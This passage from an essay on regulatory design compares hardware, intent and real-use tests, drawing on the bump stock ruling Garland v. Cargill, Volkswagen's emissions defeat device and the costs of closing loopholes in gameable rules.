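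Safety regulation works even when people can't pay damages, but in the 1983 model the regulator doesn't know how much harm each person could cause, so it sets one standard for everyone. Requiring a shut-off sensor on every sprayer may be excessive in a remote desert field and inadequate beside a school. Combining regulation with liability usually works better. The regulator can set a somewhat lower minimum, and the fear of lawsuits makes the contractor beside the school do more. If that contractor has almost nothing to lose, however, the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing and safety depends entirely on regulation.

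A hardware test works much like this kind of regulation, and a test of actual harm works much like a lawsuit. A test of probable harm is closer to regulation, because an official has to estimate the danger in advance. Intent tests can work either way. An end-use licence applies before the sale, while a prosecution for a planned attack may come only after the attack.

Waiting for harm costs less to administer when harm is rare. According to the 2008 survey, lawsuits cost at least a dollar to run for every dollar that victims receive. But the invented example would produce at most 20 lawsuits, while an inspection scheme would have to cover 100,000 drones.

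Shavell's models mostly concern accidents, whereas the 20 misusers want to cause harm. Prison can deter some people who have no money, but not someone who doesn't expect to survive. The gunman who killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in October 2017 shot himself before police entered his hotel room. He could not be punished, which is a strong reason to control the weapon in advance, although the law that did so had a gap.

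### Bump stocks and the words of a hardware test

US law restricts machine guns, and the core of its definition dates from 1934. The definition covers any weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically", without manual reloading, and "by a single function of the trigger". It also covers weapons that are designed to fire this way or could easily be restored to do so. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether those words cover a semi-automatic rifle with a bump stock, the accessory that the Las Vegas gunman used.

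A semi-automatic rifle fires one shot each time the shooter operates the trigger. A bump stock replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest slide back and forth. Recoil pushes the rifle back, the shooter's other hand pushes it forward, and the trigger bumps against the stationary trigger finger again. The dissenting opinion put the resulting rate at 400 to 800 rounds a minute. Without a bump stock, an ordinary person can fire the same rifle about 60 times a minute and a professional up to 180, while a military M16 fires 700 to 950 rounds a minute.

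The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) decided on more than ten occasions that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun. It reversed that position after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, and a 2018 rule gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two and sued to challenge the rule.

The Court ruled 6–3 for Cargill. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the trigger has to reset after every shot, so each bump is a separate function of the trigger, however quickly it follows the last. The majority also held that the rifle does not fire "automatically", because the shooter must keep pushing forward with the right amount of force. Thomas noted that Congress could have written a limit on the rate of fire but chose different words.

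In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor interpreted "function of the trigger" as what the shooter does to start the firing. On that reading, someone with a bump stock pulls the trigger once and keeps pushing forward, much as someone with an M16 pulls it once and keeps holding it. This reading had some historical support, because the president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, had used it to mean a single pull.

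Sotomayor and the majority also disagreed about evasion. Sotomayor argued that courts should avoid readings that make a law easy to escape, and quoted a seller's boast that its product was "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". The majority answered that the law still covered every traditional machine gun, so it was far from useless. It added that a practised shooter can bump-fire without any accessory. Sotomayor replied that this takes strength and skill, which the bump stock largely replaces.

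Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, conceded that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between the two weapons. He still thought the text was clear and that Congress should amend it. The ruling therefore left a gap between the mechanism the law describes and the law's likely purpose, and at least one company had openly advertised that gap to customers.

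The statute also has an intent test, which covers any part "designed and intended" to convert a weapon into a machine gun. That test does not cover bump stocks, because on the majority's reading a rifle fitted with one is not a machine gun. An intent test that relies on a hardware definition has the same gaps as the definition.

Since 1982, ATF has classified motorised devices that repeatedly work a rifle's trigger as machine guns. An appeals court agreed in 2003, in a case about a motor and a fishing reel, and Cargill didn't challenge those decisions. A motorised rifle mount that fires a burst after one command from its owner could therefore be an illegal machine gun, even with an ordinary rifle on it. It is less clear what counts as the trigger when software decides on each shot.

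### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Emission limits for cars are a consequence test based on probable harm. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and lung disease whatever engine produces them, so regulators limit the gases and leave the engineering to the carmaker. This avoids defining a mechanism, but it requires measuring the gases. For decades, officials relied mainly on a laboratory test in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds.

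Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The engine's computer monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In the laboratory, the car speeds up and slows down on schedule while nobody steers. When the readings matched that pattern, the software ran the emission controls properly. On the road, it switched to settings that made them much less effective.

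The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, uncovered the problem while testing diesel cars sold in the United States, which it expected to be clean and hoped to use as an example for Europe. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three of these cars with measuring equipment on board, in a project that cost well under $100,000. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit.

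California's regulators and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after officials refused to approve its models for the following year. The EPA announced on 18 September that about 482,000 cars in the United States emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

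The punishment was severe. In a 2016 settlement, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American courts sent one manager to prison for seven years and an engineer for 40 months. In 2025 a German court convicted four more former employees and sentenced two of them to prison.

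Lawsuits over the health effects alone would probably have achieved little. Nobody with asthma could show which car had caused an attack, and Shavell's 1983 paper lists widely dispersed or hard-to-trace harm as a reason victims may never sue. Car owners could sue because Volkswagen had deceived them about what they were buying. American law also separately prohibits "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving, so the government could prove a violation from the software and road tests without finding anyone the gas had injured.

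Volkswagen's cars had passed the official test, which is a problem for proposals to protect companies that comply with safety standards. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance should sometimes block lawsuits and sometimes only reduce the penalties, because fear of lawsuits can discourage valuable innovation. Their argument is reasonable when the standard measures the real danger. A company that designs its product to behave differently during the test should get no protection, but a court may need years to discover that it did.

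A weed sprayer could pass a test in a similar way. If inspectors always check its person detector with the same orange mannequin at the same distance, a dishonest manufacturer could program it to recognise the mannequin. An honest manufacturer might get a similar result by accident if its engineers adjusted the detector until it passed and never tried it on anyone who looked different, such as a child in a green coat.

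### What it costs to repair each rule

Legislators can add a missing device to a list, demand evidence of intent that is harder to fake, or test products where people actually use them. Each change makes the rule harder to game, but much of the added burden falls on honest people.

| Repair | Main cost | Gaming that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Update the list or definition | Delay, redesign, and owners whose equipment becomes illegal | A new device just outside the new wording |
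| Require outside evidence of intent | Paperwork, delay and loss of privacy, mostly for innocent buyers | Borrowed licences, front companies and resale |
| Test in real use | Equipment and staff, and less repeatable results | Software changes after the test |

Updating a list is simple in principle but can be politically difficult. Within days of the Las Vegas shooting, members of Congress introduced bills to ban bump stocks. None had become law more than six years later, when the Supreme Court struck down ATF's attempt to ban them by reinterpreting the existing definition. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, had correctly warned in 2018 that the agency lacked the authority and that its reasoning would be vulnerable in court.

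An agency with clear authority can act faster. The Commerce Department took about a year to extend its export controls to the chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the original limit. But a manufacturer can sell many chips in a year, and it can start designing to the new limit as soon as officials publish it.

State legislatures can fill gaps, though courts and officials may reopen them. Florida banned bump stocks in 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland. The state's attorney general deemed the ban unconstitutional in November 2026, according to *Florida's Bump Stock Ban Might Be on Its Way Out* (Charles, 2026). Three months earlier, part of the 1934 firearms law had lapsed after a federal judge's decision in Texas (Diaz, 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*). That decision made silencers easier to buy.

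A legislature could instead define machine guns by their rate of fire, which would cover devices nobody has invented yet. But it would have to decide whose shooting to measure, since a professional fires the same rifle three times as fast as an ordinary owner. If it set the limit at 300 rounds a minute, somebody would probably sell a device that fires 290.

Intent tests need a different fix because misusers can learn which answers pass. Sellers of unapproved drugs print "research use only" on the label, and a drone buyer can say "for crops". Suppose such answers cut the number of misusers caught in the invented example from 18 to six. Innocent buyers don't change their answers, so the screen still flags about 2,000 of them, and only about 0.3 per cent of its flags are now correct.

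Officials can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the buyer's word, such as a spraying licence, a farm registration or an order far too large for the land. A second check as accurate as the original screen would leave about 16 misusers and 40 innocent buyers under suspicion, so 29 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which they often won't. For example, a new farmer with no sales history and a rented field may look suspicious both times.

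Checking every buyer would catch more people who have learned to give the right answers. At $200 each, 100,000 checks would cost $20 million, or at least $1 million per misuser. Even a perfect check at the point of sale doesn't cover the next owner if the buyer resells the drone, and export officials already find it hard to trace diversion through dealers.

Testing in real use makes a consequence test harder to cheat, but the results vary more. In September 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests with portable equipment for new types of car. Traffic, hills and weather affect emissions, so the first rules allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU later reduced this to 1.43 times. Even the first road limit was much stricter in practice than a laboratory test that a car could pass while emitting 20 times the limit outside.

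Keeping some details of the test secret also helps. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers that it might test their cars under additional driving conditions. That makes a test harder for software to recognise. But an honest manufacturer also knows less about what it must pass, and loses some of the clarity that Kaplow considers an advantage of rules. Regulators can limit this loss by publishing the emission limit and keeping only the route secret.

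To test the weed sprayer, inspectors could buy machines from ordinary dealers and run them in working fields, with dummies of different sizes crossing the rows. They would have to repeat at least some of these tests after each software update. Records from farmers' own machines would cost less and cover far more spraying, but the manufacturer usually controls those records, and they may omit people the detector missed.
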